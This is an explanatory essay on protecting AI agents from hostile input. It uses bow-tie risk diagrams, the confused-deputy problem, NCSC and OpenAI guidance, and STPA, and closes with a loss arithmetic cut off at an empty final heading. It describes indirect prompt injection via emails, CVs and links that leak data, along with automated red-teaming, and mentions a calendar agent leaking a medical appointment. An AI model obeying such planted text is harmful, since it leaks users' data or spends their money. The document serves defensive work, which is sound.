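# Detecting Hostile Input and Limiting the Damage AI Agents Can Do

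## Agents, hostile input and the bow-tie diagram

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as an email account, a browser, a database or a command line. Much of the work people give agents involves reading material from strangers, such as incoming mail, web pages and shared files. Any of it can contain hostile input, which is text that an attacker wrote to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. An agent that follows hostile input can leak documents, send money or delete files, using permissions that its user granted for other purposes.

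A detecting barrier works only if it recognises something as hostile or wrong. An example is a filter that scans incoming mail for planted instructions. A limiting barrier bounds what the agent can do or makes the effects reversible. For example, a daily cap on the agent's spending holds whether or not anyone has noticed an attack. Detectors miss some attacks and hold up some harmless mail, and limits make the agent less useful. Developers have to decide how much effort to put into each.

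Engineers in chemical plants and on oil platforms have long faced a similar decision. Many of them use a bow-tie diagram to make it, with causes on the left, one unwanted event in the middle and consequences on the right. The diagram also works fairly well for agents, once it is clear how an agent goes wrong.

### How text from a tool can redirect an agent

Every agent runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. A program around the model combines standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into a prompt, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop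 ends when the model returns a final message, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

The model only produces text that requests an action, and ordinary software carries the action out. A developer can therefore always put a check between the request and the action that does not depend on the model. The weakness is that the tool's output goes back into the prompt. Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email. The model requests the messages, and the program fetches them and adds their full text to the prompt beside the user's request. If one message contains a request addressed to the assistant, the prompt now holds two requests, and the model's next tool call may act on either. The planted text also stays in the prompt. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the whole of the previous one, so a sentence that had no effect at step three is still present at step thirty,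 at least until the program condenses a long conversation to save space.

Codex labels the parts of a prompt to indicate how much weight each should have. The labels rank from system, the highest, through developer and user to assistant. But the labels are only more input to the model. Agents read untrusted text as part of their job, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of how agents fail, reports that current models do not reliably separate such text from trusted instructions.

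Prompt injection got its name in September 2022, after Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, followed an instruction contained in a sentence it was supposed to translate. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the term by analogy with SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a database command. Databases have a good protection against SQL injection: the programmer passes the command and the visitor's text separately, and the database handles the text only as data. Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models, but added a note in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on their current architecture.

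In those first examples, the hostile text went straight into the model's input box. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described indirect prompt injection, the version that matters most for agents. The attacker has no access to the model and plants text where the model will later retrieve it. They demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4. They also named email assistants as a target, partly because an assistant that both reads and sends mail could forward the planted text to other mailboxes.

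*Trustworthy Agentic AI* cites a benchmark that ran 1,054 test cases of indirect injection on 30 agents. Roughly a quarter of the attacks on an agent built on GPT-4 succeeded. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the figure is evidence that the weakness was common, but it is a poor guide to how often such attacks succeed now.

### The confused deputy

Computer security researchers called this kind of trick the confused deputy problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The staff gave the compiler permission to write files in its home directory so that it could save statistics on how people used the programming language. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could ask the compiler to write debugging output to a file of their choice, and one user chose the billing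 file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

The compiler held authority from two sources, its operators and its user, and had no way to keep them apart. Hardy considered obvious fixes, such as having the compiler check for suspicious file names. But the billing file was not the only sensitive file, the directory's name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and some requests to write there might be legitimate. He rejected the checks and preferred to change what the compiler could do. Instead of a file name, the user would provide a "capability", a token that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. A user with no right to write to the billing file has no such token to provide, so the compiler no longer needs to recognize a bad request. The checks and capabilities closely resemble detecting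 and limiting barriers, respectively.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents. In an indirect injection, text that enters as data ends up working as an instruction, so the attacker starts an action that the agent carries out with the user's authority. The paper argues that filtering text treats only the symptom if authority is left unconstrained, and that constraining authority still deals with only part of the cause if the influence of untrusted text isn't modelled. David C goes further in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies.

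*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, only for cases where the logged-in user lacks a permission that the agent holds, as when an employee asks an agent with access to the personnel database for everyone's salary. That definition excludes a hostile email that makes a manager's assistant leak files, if the manager has permission to read them. The wider definition, which covers any program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them, fits agents better.

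### The bow-tie diagram

The standard handbook on bow-tie diagrams in the process industries is *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018), by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) and the Energy Institute. A bow-tie starts from a hazard, meaning an operation, activity or material that could do harm. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's guidance page *Top event* uses the example of driving on a busy motorway. At the centre of the diagram is the top event, the point at which someone loses control of the hazard. In the motorway example, the driver loses control of the car. This is an unsafe state but not yet an accident, because the car is sliding but has not hit anything.

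Causes (a wet road, a burst tyre) lie to the left of the knot, and consequences (a collision, an injury) lie to the right. Prevention barriers, such as good tyres, sit on the paths from causes to the top event. Mitigation barriers, such as seat belts, sit on the paths from the top event to consequences. Most manuals call the causes "threats", but guidance from ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, warns that the term does not have its security meaning in a bow-tie.

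A degradation factor, which some manuals call an escalation factor, is a condition that weakens or defeats a barrier. If the barrier is tyres, worn tread is a degradation factor and a yearly inspection is the matching degradation control.

Nobody is sure where the diagram began. Pilkington, in *How to Use Bow Tie Diagrams*, reports that it probably grew out of the cause-consequence diagrams of the 1970s and was first called a butterfly diagram. Pilkington also reports that David Gill of the British chemical company ICI is thought to have developed the method and given it its present name. The earliest known mention is in ICI's notes for a hazard analysis course at the University of Queensland in 1979. Few companies used it for major hazards before 1988, when the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea. Lord Cullen's inquiry concluded that the industry understood far too little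 about the hazards of its operations. Shell paid for research at the universities of Leiden and Manchester that developed the method further, and by the end of the 1990s many other companies had adopted it.

The bow-tie diagram combines two older tools, the fault tree and the event tree, which *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) briefly defines. A fault tree works backward from an unwanted event to the combinations of failures that could produce it, connecting them with AND and OR gates. An event tree works forward from a single event to its possible outcomes, with a branch wherever a barrier might succeed or fail. Laying the fault tree on its side and joining it to the event tree at the event they share produces the bow-tie shape.

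A bow-tie diagram implies logic gates without drawing them. The causes on the left feed an OR gate, since any one of them can cause the top event. A barrier is an AND gate. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) writes it as AND(*F*, *M*), meaning that the failure *F* spreads only if the barrier *M* also fails. Unlike an event tree, a bow-tie omits the branches where a barrier succeeds and the sequence stops, and shows only those that lead to harm. CCPS and the Energy Institute treat the diagram as a qualitative tool whose main advantage is that people who are not risk specialists can read it.

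Chaining AND gates is reassuring only if the barriers fail independently. CCPS and the Energy Institute require every barrier to be effective, independent and auditable, and they define independence as having no significant common fault that would degrade two barriers on a path at once. This is hard to achieve for agents, because a classifier and an agent built on similar language models may both misread the same sentence, and an attacker, unlike corrosion, will search for such sentences.

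Security researchers use the diagram anyway. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* describes a variant with attack trees on the left side, so that an intruder's steps appear alongside ordinary component failures. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) applies the method to power stations. For AI, Koessler and Schuett (2023) recommended bow-ties in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* because they are simple and focus on controls. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) include bow-ties among the tools they adapt to advanced systems. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, had 35 developers at IBM draw bow-ties for their own agents.

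A long-standing objection to the bow-tie diagram is that it is too linear, because harm in complex systems often comes from interactions rather than a chain of failures. CCPS and the Energy Institute reply that the diagram requires no assumption about the mechanism along each path. The objection still has some force for agents, because an agent's output can become its input. For example, an assistant may save a planted instruction in its notes and read it later, which turns a consequence on the right of the diagram into a cause on the left.

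### A bow-tie for an email assistant

For example, an assistant might read a manager's email and be able to send mail, open files and pay invoices. The hazard is that a single program reads text from strangers and can also take these actions. The left side of the diagram shows the routes by which hostile input can arrive: a message from an outsider, an attached invoice, a shared file that other people can edit, or a message from a colleague whose account an attacker has taken over.

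The top event is that the agent adopts an attacker's instruction. The agent has not yet sent any email or moved any money, so this event fits the aviation authority's description of an unsafe state that is not yet an accident. The right side of the diagram shows the different kinds of consequences. The agent can email out a confidential file, cause the company to pay a false invoice, change or delete files, or pass the planted text on to other people's assistants.

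Now add six barriers:

- An input classifier reads each incoming text and tries to tell hostile input from ordinary mail.
- Trained resistance is the effect of training the model to disregard instructions that turn up in the material it reads.
- Human approval means that a person looks at certain actions before the assistant carries them out.
- A filter on outgoing text checks whether a message contains something that should not leave the company.
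- A payment cap refuses any payment that would take the day's total above a set sum.
- A backup lets the company restore files that the assistant has damaged or deleted.

The input classifier and trained resistance act before the agent adopts the instruction, so they belong on the left of the diagram. The remaining barriers act afterwards and belong on the right. Each barrier has its own degradation factors. A person who sees fifty approval requests a day may stop reading them. A classifier may receive an attack unlike anything in its training data. Someone may raise the payment cap for one large supplier and forget to lower it again. A backup gives little protection if the assistant's account can delete it. The degradation control in that case is to keep the backup under a separate account.

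The UK Civil Aviation Authority advises analysts to move the top event left or right if the diagram does not examine the risk they care about. If the top event becomes "an unauthorised action is executed", some controls change sides even though the assistant stays the same. Human approval moves to the left, because the manager sees the payment request before any money moves. The filter on outgoing text also moves to the left, because it stops a message before it leaves. The payment cap ends up on both sides, because it blocks payment of a false invoice above the limit but only limits the loss from a smaller one. The classifier and trained resistance stay on the left, and the backup stays on the right.

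Adoption is the better top event here because the diagram then shows which barriers remain once the model is following the attacker, and anyone dividing effort between barriers needs to see that. Placing the top event at execution would hide this by putting human approval and the outgoing filter on the same side as the input classifier. There is still a case for execution, because an executed action leaves a record, such as the mail server's log of a message or the bank's log of a payment. Adoption happens inside the model, and an investigator can only infer it from the tool calls that follow.

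### Recognition and timing are separate questions

The safety literature separates a barrier's side of the diagram from how the barrier works, though it is easy to assume that barriers on the left detect and those on the right limit damage. Sklet (2006), in *Safety barriers*, describes barriers by their purpose, which is to prevent, control or mitigate undesired events, and separately classifies barrier systems as passive or active. Wolters Kluwer's *Barrier types*, a guide that draws on the same work, adds that a barrier's type is inherent to it while its function is relative. In the email assistant example, moving the top event changed which side human approval falls on, but not what the manager must notice for approval to work.

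Plant engineers divide barriers into active and passive, which is close to dividing them by whether they must recognise something as hostile or wrong. CCPS and the Energy Institute define an active barrier as one that must detect, decide and act. Passive hardware, such as the wall around a storage tank that holds back a spill, works without taking any action. The two divisions don't match exactly for agents, because a barrier can be active without recognising anything as hostile or wrong. A payment cap is active because software has to read an amount, compare it with a limit and refuse the payment if it is over. But the software checks only the amount, so it blocks a legitimate invoice over the limit just as it blocks a false one.

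| Barrier | Must it recognise something as hostile or wrong? | Side if the top event is adoption | Side if the top event is execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | Yes, hostile text | Left | Left |
| Trained resistance | Yes, text that the model should not obey | Left | Left |
| Human approval | Yes, an action the user did not want | Right | Left |
| Filter on outgoing text | Yes, information that should not leave | Right | Left |
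| Payment cap | No | Right | Left for payments over the cap, right for the rest |
| Backup | No | Right | Right |

Some of these entries are debatable. Trained resistance counts as detection because it works only when the model treats the planted sentence differently from the user's request, even though the model doesn't label what it reads as hostile or safe. When the model fails to make that distinction, the attack succeeds, just as it does when a classifier misses. The backup depends less on detection. Somebody has to notice that files are missing before restoring them, but a missing folder is much easier to notice than a planted sentence in an email, and the copy exists whether or not anyone discovers the attack.

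The right-hand side of the diagram includes detectors as well as limits, and the filter on outgoing text is the clearest case of a detector there. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a working example called Safe Url. It is meant for cases where an attacker has already persuaded the agent, and it tries to detect when information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission. Safe Url belongs on the right because it acts after adoption, but it is still a detector, with a miss rate (the share of harmful transmissions it lets through) and a false-alarm rate (the share of harmless ones it stops).

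The outgoing filter's task may well be easier than the input classifier's. OpenAI compares spotting a well-made injection to spotting a lie, often without the necessary context, whereas the outgoing filter can compare a message with information known to be in the conversation. An attack that gets past one may not get past the other, which helps make the two checks independent. Even so, a leak that the filter fails to recognise leaves the company. OpenAI also gives an example of a safeguard that doesn't depend on recognising an attack. A customer-service agent, human or AI, works with software that limits the refunds it can give, so a customer who deceives the agent can get only so much.

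Limits can also be placed on the left side of the diagram, although none of the six barriers is an example. The company could allow the assistant to open mail only from its own staff. This would keep outsiders' text away from the model without anyone having to judge whether it is hostile, but the assistant could no longer read suppliers' invoices.

People who are new to bow-ties tend to neglect the right-hand side. In a controlled experiment from 2019, Meland, Bernsmed and colleagues found that students drawing bow-ties for security problems covered most of the same causes and consequences as experts. But the students concentrated on preventive barriers, while experienced professionals seemed to balance these with reactive ones. Filling in the right-hand side does not by itself protect against failures of recognition, though. The email assistant has four barriers on that side. If the manager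 fails to notice that an invoice is false and approves it, and the filter passes a confidential attachment, only the payment cap and the backup are left. The cap limits what the company can lose on the invoice, but neither barrier can undo the leak of the attachment.

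## The argument for limiting damage first, and the replies to it

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises developers to put more effort into constraining what an agent can do than into keeping hostile text away from it. David C, its technical director for platforms research, gave the reasons in the December 2025 post where he called language models inherently confusable deputies. OpenAI reached a similar view in March 2026 by comparing agents with customer-service staff, though it also relies heavily on training. The replies to this position show where it stops being useful, but they don't refute it.

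### The NCSC's argument

A language model doesn't separate commands from data as a database can. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can train the model to prioritize instructions over data, mark outside text as data, or scan for attacks. David C sees all of these as attempts to impose that distinction on a technology that lacks it. He concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as thoroughly as they can prevent SQL injection.

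An attacker who steers the model can also use its tools, so a developer should assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to them. For the email assistant, that means asking what a stranger could do with the manager's mailbox, files and payment account, which doesn't depend on how good the input classifier is.

If developers can't eliminate the risk of injection, and an agent's tools determine how much damage an injection can do, then developers should concentrate on the tools. David C recommends deterministic safeguards, which constrain the system's actions through rules in ordinary software rather than a language model's judgment. A system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

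He also passes on a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can email the manager but can't open the company's files or pay its invoices, so the assistant shouldn't be able to do either while it is working on a stranger's email. Planted text stays in the prompt, so the restriction has to last as long as the text is there.

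The premise about architecture doesn't show how often attacks succeed. People also take in orders and information through the same eyes and ears, and some are rarely fooled. The argument also needs the premise that attackers persist and learn. Touzet and colleagues illustrate this with phishing. A risk model that treats attempts as independent will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach, because an attacker who has failed a hundred times uses those failures to design the next attempt. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, add that a persistent attacker may need only one success. A miss rate that would be acceptable for random faults can therefore be too high for attacks.

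Limits have gaps too, as *MATRA* (2026), a method for modelling attacks on agents, shows. In one of its cases, giving an agent read-only access to a database stopped an attacker from taking actions there, and the analysts' risk score fell from 6 (high) to 3 (moderate). In another case, a sandbox blocked the ways of sending data out that relied on running code, but data could still leave in messages or through formatted content that loads when someone views it. A developer who relies on limits has to find every way data can leave. That is still more manageable than listing attacks, because the developer chose the agent's tools, whereas David C points out that an attacker can rephrase an attack in endless ways.

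The NCSC has since co-written guidance on agents with security agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the British summary warns against giving agents overly broad access and says problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review.

### OpenAI's comparison with customer service

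OpenAI reports that the most effective attacks in practice increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation that fraudsters use on people. In a test of one attack that outside researchers reported in 2025, ChatGPT did what the attacker wanted 50% of the time when the user asked it to research the day's emails. Some companies sell "AI firewalls", which classify text as hostile or ordinary before the agent reads it, but OpenAI says they don't usually catch attacks this well developed. OpenAI compares detecting these attacks to spotting a lie without the necessary context. Suppose a message claims to follow up on something the manager agreed to last week. Whether it is hostile depends on whether the manager agreed to it, and the classifier may have no way to find out.

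OpenAI's customer-service example is based on a problem companies already face with their own staff. An employer sets rules about refunds but expects some customers to get around them by lying or making threats, so its software both caps refunds and flags possible phishing emails.

The comparison is a good one, but it leaves out that copies of a model are much more alike than workers, who may not all fall for the same story. An attack that works in one conversation may work in thousands. A cap on refunds per conversation would then do little to limit the total, so the company would also need a cap across all conversations.

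OpenAI combines this comparison with source-sink analysis, an older technique from software security. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The email assistant's sources include incoming messages and shared files, and its sinks include sending mail and paying invoices. An attack needs a path from a source to a sink, so a developer can list the paths and put a barrier on each one without predicting what the attacker will write. OpenAI aims to ensure that dangerous actions and transfers of sensitive information never happen silently.

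Willison applies similar reasoning to data theft with his "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, describes a proposal to prohibit agents from having all three at once. The email assistant has all three, which is why a planted message could make it forward the manager's correspondence. The company could block that route by letting the assistant send mail only to approved recipients.

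Safe Url guards against one kind of data leak, which happens when an agent opens a link. The site that receives a request can record the web address, so an attacker who persuades an agent to open an address containing private data can read that data in the site's logs, and the user may notice nothing. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) first explains why a list of trusted sites isn't enough. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link that starts at a trusted site can end at the attacker's. A strict list also produces frequent false alarms, which can teach people to click through warnings without thinking.

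Instead, OpenAI checks the whole address against an index of public web pages. The crawler that builds the index has no access to users' conversations or accounts, so an address in it is much less likely to contain a particular user's secrets. If the exact address is in the index, the agent can open it automatically. If it isn't, ChatGPT either looks for another site or warns the user and waits for a decision.

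Safe Url works partly as a limit on links, because it stops every address that isn't in the index without judging whether the address looks suspicious. This includes harmless addresses. For example, some sites ask OpenAI not to catalogue them, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* explains that all links to those sites require confirmation. The user then has to decide whether a link would leak information, and not every transfer of personal information is a leak. A link to a car-search service might reveal that the user lives in London, but the search needs that information to be useful. Being in the index also doesn't make a page trustworthy, and any hostile text on it still reaches the model.

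### Trained resistance and its advantages

OpenAI says most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because safety training leads the agent to refuse. If so, a developer might reasonably want to keep improving that training before restricting what the agent can do.

The best case for this is in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train a language model to attack the agent in its web browser. During each attempt, the attacking model can test a draft in a simulator, see the agent's simulated response, including its private reasoning, and revise the draft. OpenAI reports that this model found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing or in outside reports, some of which led the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. The company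 then trains the agent against the successful attacks and releases the new version to all users.

Outsiders don't see the agent's private reasoning and may not have as much computing power, so OpenAI can hope to find attacks before they do. Training protects against harms that nobody thought to limit, and it doesn't take any tools away from the user.

This does not refute the NCSC's argument. OpenAI's claim about most attacks covers only those it is aware of, which excludes any that succeed unnoticed. The company itself says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved and that deterministic guarantees against it are difficult. It also advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites when a task doesn't require an account, which limits the damage a successful attack can do. How well current models resist attacks that adapt to their defences has to be measured in experiments.

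### What limits cost

An agent is useful because it can read material from many places and act on it. Every limit removes some of that ability, and a user who finds the limits too tight may turn them off or switch to a product without them, losing the protection.

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode shows the trade-off. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* explains that the mode deterministically disables tools an attacker could use to extract data. Browsing works only with stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI says most users don't need it, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommends it for people at elevated risk because of who they are, what they work on or the data they handle.

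Willison (2026) approves of the design because the restrictions don't depend on an AI system that an attacker could also subvert. But he infers from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attempt to extract data, which seems right. OpenAI built the strict limits but chose not to impose them on everyone, presumably because most people would lose more in usefulness than they would gain in safety. Whether to impose the limits depends on the user as well as on how well they work.

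Some limits also reduce an agent's usefulness much more than others. Willison thinks restricting the routes by which data can leave a system is by far the easiest way to break the trifecta without making the system much less useful. Withdrawing permissions after each task is harder on the user, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, because much of an agent's value comes from recurring jobs such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day. The Forum therefore accepts classifiers as a complement where deterministic controls alone would reduce usefulness too much. Experiments on permissions and data-flow rules have measured this loss of usefulness.

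### Harm inside a useful permission

The NCSC's own example of an indirect injection is harder to address by limiting what the model can do. A recruiter uses a language model to score CVs, and a candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it. The attack works even if the model has no email account, payment tool or access to files and can only recommend candidates, because a recommendation is all the attacker wants.

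Narrower permissions don't help when a model screens CVs, because the harmful output and the useful output are both approvals. The rule about dropping privileges doesn't help much either. A candidate has no right to approve their own application, so a model that reads a CV would have no right to approve it, which would make the system useless to the recruiter. The company can limit the damage by capping how many candidates the model approves or by interviewing every approved candidate before making an offer. But someone still has to recognise that an approved candidate is unsuitable, and a better candidate may have lost the place on the list.

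The same problem arises within any limit. A refund worker allowed to give £50 can give it to a liar, and an assistant allowed to write to customers can tell them something false. Limits can make these harms smaller or rarer, but somebody or something still has to distinguish good uses of a permission from bad ones. This is the best reason to keep paying for detection even where the limits are excellent.

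### Detection as a warning

A payment cap that blocks a false invoice does not discourage the attacker from sending another. A company that detects the attack can block the sender, warn other staff and find out how the message got in. OpenAI says it can also reproduce techniques from real attacks internally and use them to improve its defences, so an attack on one user can help protect others.

David C argues that failed tool calls may reveal an attack early, because an attacker will probably have to refine it before it works. He recommends recording enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output as well as its tool use. But an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the same product leaves no failed calls in the target's records.

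Limits often produce these early signs. When an assistant restricted to approved recipients tries to write to an unknown address, the mail software refuses, and the refusal is a clear event that someone can count. An unrestricted assistant would have sent the message, and the record would look like ordinary mail. A tight limit makes detection easier, provided somebody reads the log, so money spent on limits doesn't always compete with money for monitoring.

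### Who can apply which safeguard

Part of the disagreement about emphasis comes from the advisers' different positions. OpenAI trains its own models, while many of the developers the NCSC addresses build systems around a model someone else trained. These developers can buy a classifier and choose which tools to connect, but they can't train the model for months against a simulated attacker.

The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility among five groups:

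- Developers of the underlying model anticipate how others will use it and work on its defences against prompt injection and against tampering with its memory.
- Deployers, who offer the agent to users, set up sandboxes, restrict access, check inputs and outputs, watch for unusual behaviour and keep records where appropriate.
- Providers of tools and harnesses supply the parts that connect a model to the outside world. A harness is the software around the model that runs its loop.
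- Third parties, such as shops and websites that agents visit, may be able to detect how much authority an agent has.
- Users choose what to use an agent for and which permissions to grant or withdraw.

The Forum observes that the model and the harness can fail in ways that are hard to predict, while the agent's environment and tools suit conventional, deterministic controls. Most companies therefore have the most control over the limits they place on an agent. This division also has a weakness, because the possible damage grows with the permissions users grant, and users often know the least about the risk. A deployer who sets narrow permissions by default spares them a decision they may not be equipped to make.

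Touzet and colleagues surveyed five sectors, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all five combine deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for the wider range of risks. The same split would work for the email assistant. The company could make it impossible for the assistant to delete the backup or empty the bank account, and rely on training and classifiers to reduce smaller, tolerable losses.

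### Failures that no single chain shows

All of this treats each barrier as something that either holds or fails on a path from cause to harm, as a bow-tie diagram does. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks this picture is badly incomplete. In *Nancy's White Papers*, she calls bow-ties the least powerful and least useful diagramming language because they oversimplify the causes of accidents and underestimate risk. A presentation on the site of SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, is milder, saying that such linear models should be judged by whether they provide the most useful explanation, not by whether they are right or wrong.

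The 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands illustrates Leveson's concern. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes how operators were warming a reactor after maintenance when the liquid inside unexpectedly reacted with the catalyst and produced gas. The liquid level in a connected vessel also rose too high, so an automatic system closed the route to the flare, which burns off waste gas, to keep liquid out of it. This also trapped the gas. Pressure rose faster than the relief devices could release it, and the reactor exploded. The protective devices had worked as their designers intended. A bow-tie diagram might show the flare protection on one path and the pressure relief on another, without showing that the first could defeat the second.

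Leveson's alternative, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a program, acts on its model of the process it controls and updates that model from feedback. Accidents can happen when the model is wrong, when feedback is late or missing, or when two controllers work against each other. Analysts first identify the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then diagram the controllers, actions and feedback. Next, they look for control actions that would be unsafe, and finally for scenarios in which those actions could occur. These scenarios can include attacks as well as mistakes.

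Doshi and colleagues apply STPA to an agent that resolves calendar clashes and can list events, change them and send email. In one example, a user adds a sensitive medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's coworkers to tell them, but the email also discloses the appointment. There is no attacker, and the agent uses only tools it is supposed to have.

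The analysis begins with the people affected. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The other attendees value prompt notice, so a late or missing email is also a loss. Analysts can then examine each action with the checklist in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which asks what happens if an action is absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. Applied to the calendar agent's emails, the checklist could produce the following:

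| Problem with the action | Example |
|---|---|
| Absent | The agent moves the meeting and tells nobody. |
| Incorrect | The email discloses the medical appointment. |
| Mistimed | The email arrives after the original meeting was due to start. |
| Out of sequence | The agent announces a new time, and the calendar then rejects the change. |
| Prolonged | Two attendees' agents keep moving the meeting in response to each other. |
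| Stopped early | Only some of the attendees receive the email. |

A bow-tie diagram centered on "the agent adopts an attacker's instruction" leaves out these failures when there is no attacker. An analyst could draw another bow-tie for the leak, but would first have to anticipate the leak. The endless rescheduling is harder to draw as a chain of causes because each agent's action causes the other's.

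STPA can also reveal conflicts between safeguards. Doshi and colleagues turn the two losses into rules that software outside the agent can enforce. One rule forbids emails that reveal an event's private details to anyone other than its attendees. The other requires an email to every attendee directly after each change. A cautious developer might enforce privacy by blocking all email once the agent has listed the calendar's events. But if the agent has to list events to find a clash, the block also stops the notices that the second rule requires. As at Moerdijk, each safeguard would work as designed, but together they would cause a loss. A less drastic option is to hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email.

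Doshi and colleagues checked their approach in Alloy, a modelling language with a tool that searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, the tool quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With the rules and user confirmations, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule an event and email the participants. The result applies to a formal model, and a real agent would also need trustworthy labels showing which data is private. Doshi and colleagues limit the approach to agents with a narrow task, because precise safety requirements are hard to write for an agent that can do almost anything.

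Evidence that STPA finds more than older methods is still thin. Leveson, who developed STPA, reports a comparison at a fertiliser plant that had suffered a hydrogen fire. Two expert teams that did not know about the fire analysed the plant's design. One used HAZOP, a standard method that looks for deviations from normal operation, and produced 436 recommended actions without identifying a design flaw that contributed to the fire. The STPA team found the causes with less than half the people and in less than half the time. The comparison covers one plant and tests STPA against HAZOP, which Leveson considers more powerful than the bow-tie method.

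The bow-tie remains much easier to use. Lee and colleagues introduced it to their interviewees in a few sentences and asked them to fill one in for a risk they had tried to reduce. For each preventive control, the interviewers asked what challenges the team had faced and what trade-offs it had made. A company has to answer the same questions when it divides effort between barriers. *Building Nonlinear, Systemic Bow Ties, Using Functional Barriers* (2024) attributes the diagram's lasting popularity to how well it prompts discussion, and proposes extending it to systems that don't behave like simple chains. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Bow-Tie Diagram* notes that analysts can colour-code the measures. Using one colour for barriers that detect attacks and another for barriers that limit damage would show any path that depends entirely on recognising an attack.

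A developer can draw the bow-tie first and then use STPA's questions to look for problems between the barriers. For the email assistant, the bow-tie shows that the payment cap still holds after the model starts following an attacker's instructions, but not that a false invoice just under the cap would use up the day's allowance, so the cap would block genuine invoices that arrive later.

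## The arithmetic of dividing effort

A company that has listed its barriers still has to decide how much to spend on each. A rough way to compare them is to estimate the loss that each would prevent. Let *N* be the number of hostile inputs an agent reads in a month, *m* the miss rate of its detecting barriers, and *S* the mean damage from each hostile input they miss. Then:

expected loss = *N* × *m* × *S*

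Better detection lowers *m*, and tighter limits lower *S*. The formula treats the two as unrelated. This seems a reasonable first assumption, because *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that injections that got past two production detectors worked about as often as those the detectors caught.

### An invented example

Suppose a company's assistant reads 10,000 documents a month and pays the invoices among them. Ten of the documents are hostile, and each one that succeeds can cost the company up to £50,000. A classifier misses 10% of hostile documents and flags 1% of harmless ones. All of these figures are hypothetical.

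The classifier catches nine hostile documents and misses one, so the expected loss is up to £50,000 a month. A classifier with a 1% miss rate would reduce this to £5,000. If the company instead keeps the old classifier and caps the damage from each missed document at £500, the expected loss is £500. Now suppose attackers adapt and half of their documents get past the classifier.

| Miss rate | Hostile documents missed per month | Expected loss without a cap | Expected loss with a £500 cap |
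|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 | £5,000 | £50 |
| 10% | 1 | £50,000 | £500 |
| 50% | 5 | £250,000 | £2,500 |

The cap does better here because it cuts the damage a hundredfold, while the better classifier cuts the miss rate only tenfold. Other numbers could reverse that result, but the effect of adaptation carries over to other cases. When attackers adapt, both losses rise fivefold, which adds £2,000 a month for the company with a cap and £200,000 for the company without one.

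These figures assume that the cap limits the total loss from one missed document. A cap of £500 per payment doesn't, because an agent following an attacker's instructions can make a hundred payments, and the loss is £50,000 again. A daily cap is better, but it resets every day. If the planted text stays in the assistant's notes for twenty working days, a cap of £500 a day allows a loss of £10,000. If someone notices after two days, the loss is at most £1,000, so *S* depends on how fast people react as well as on the limits.

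### Repeated attempts

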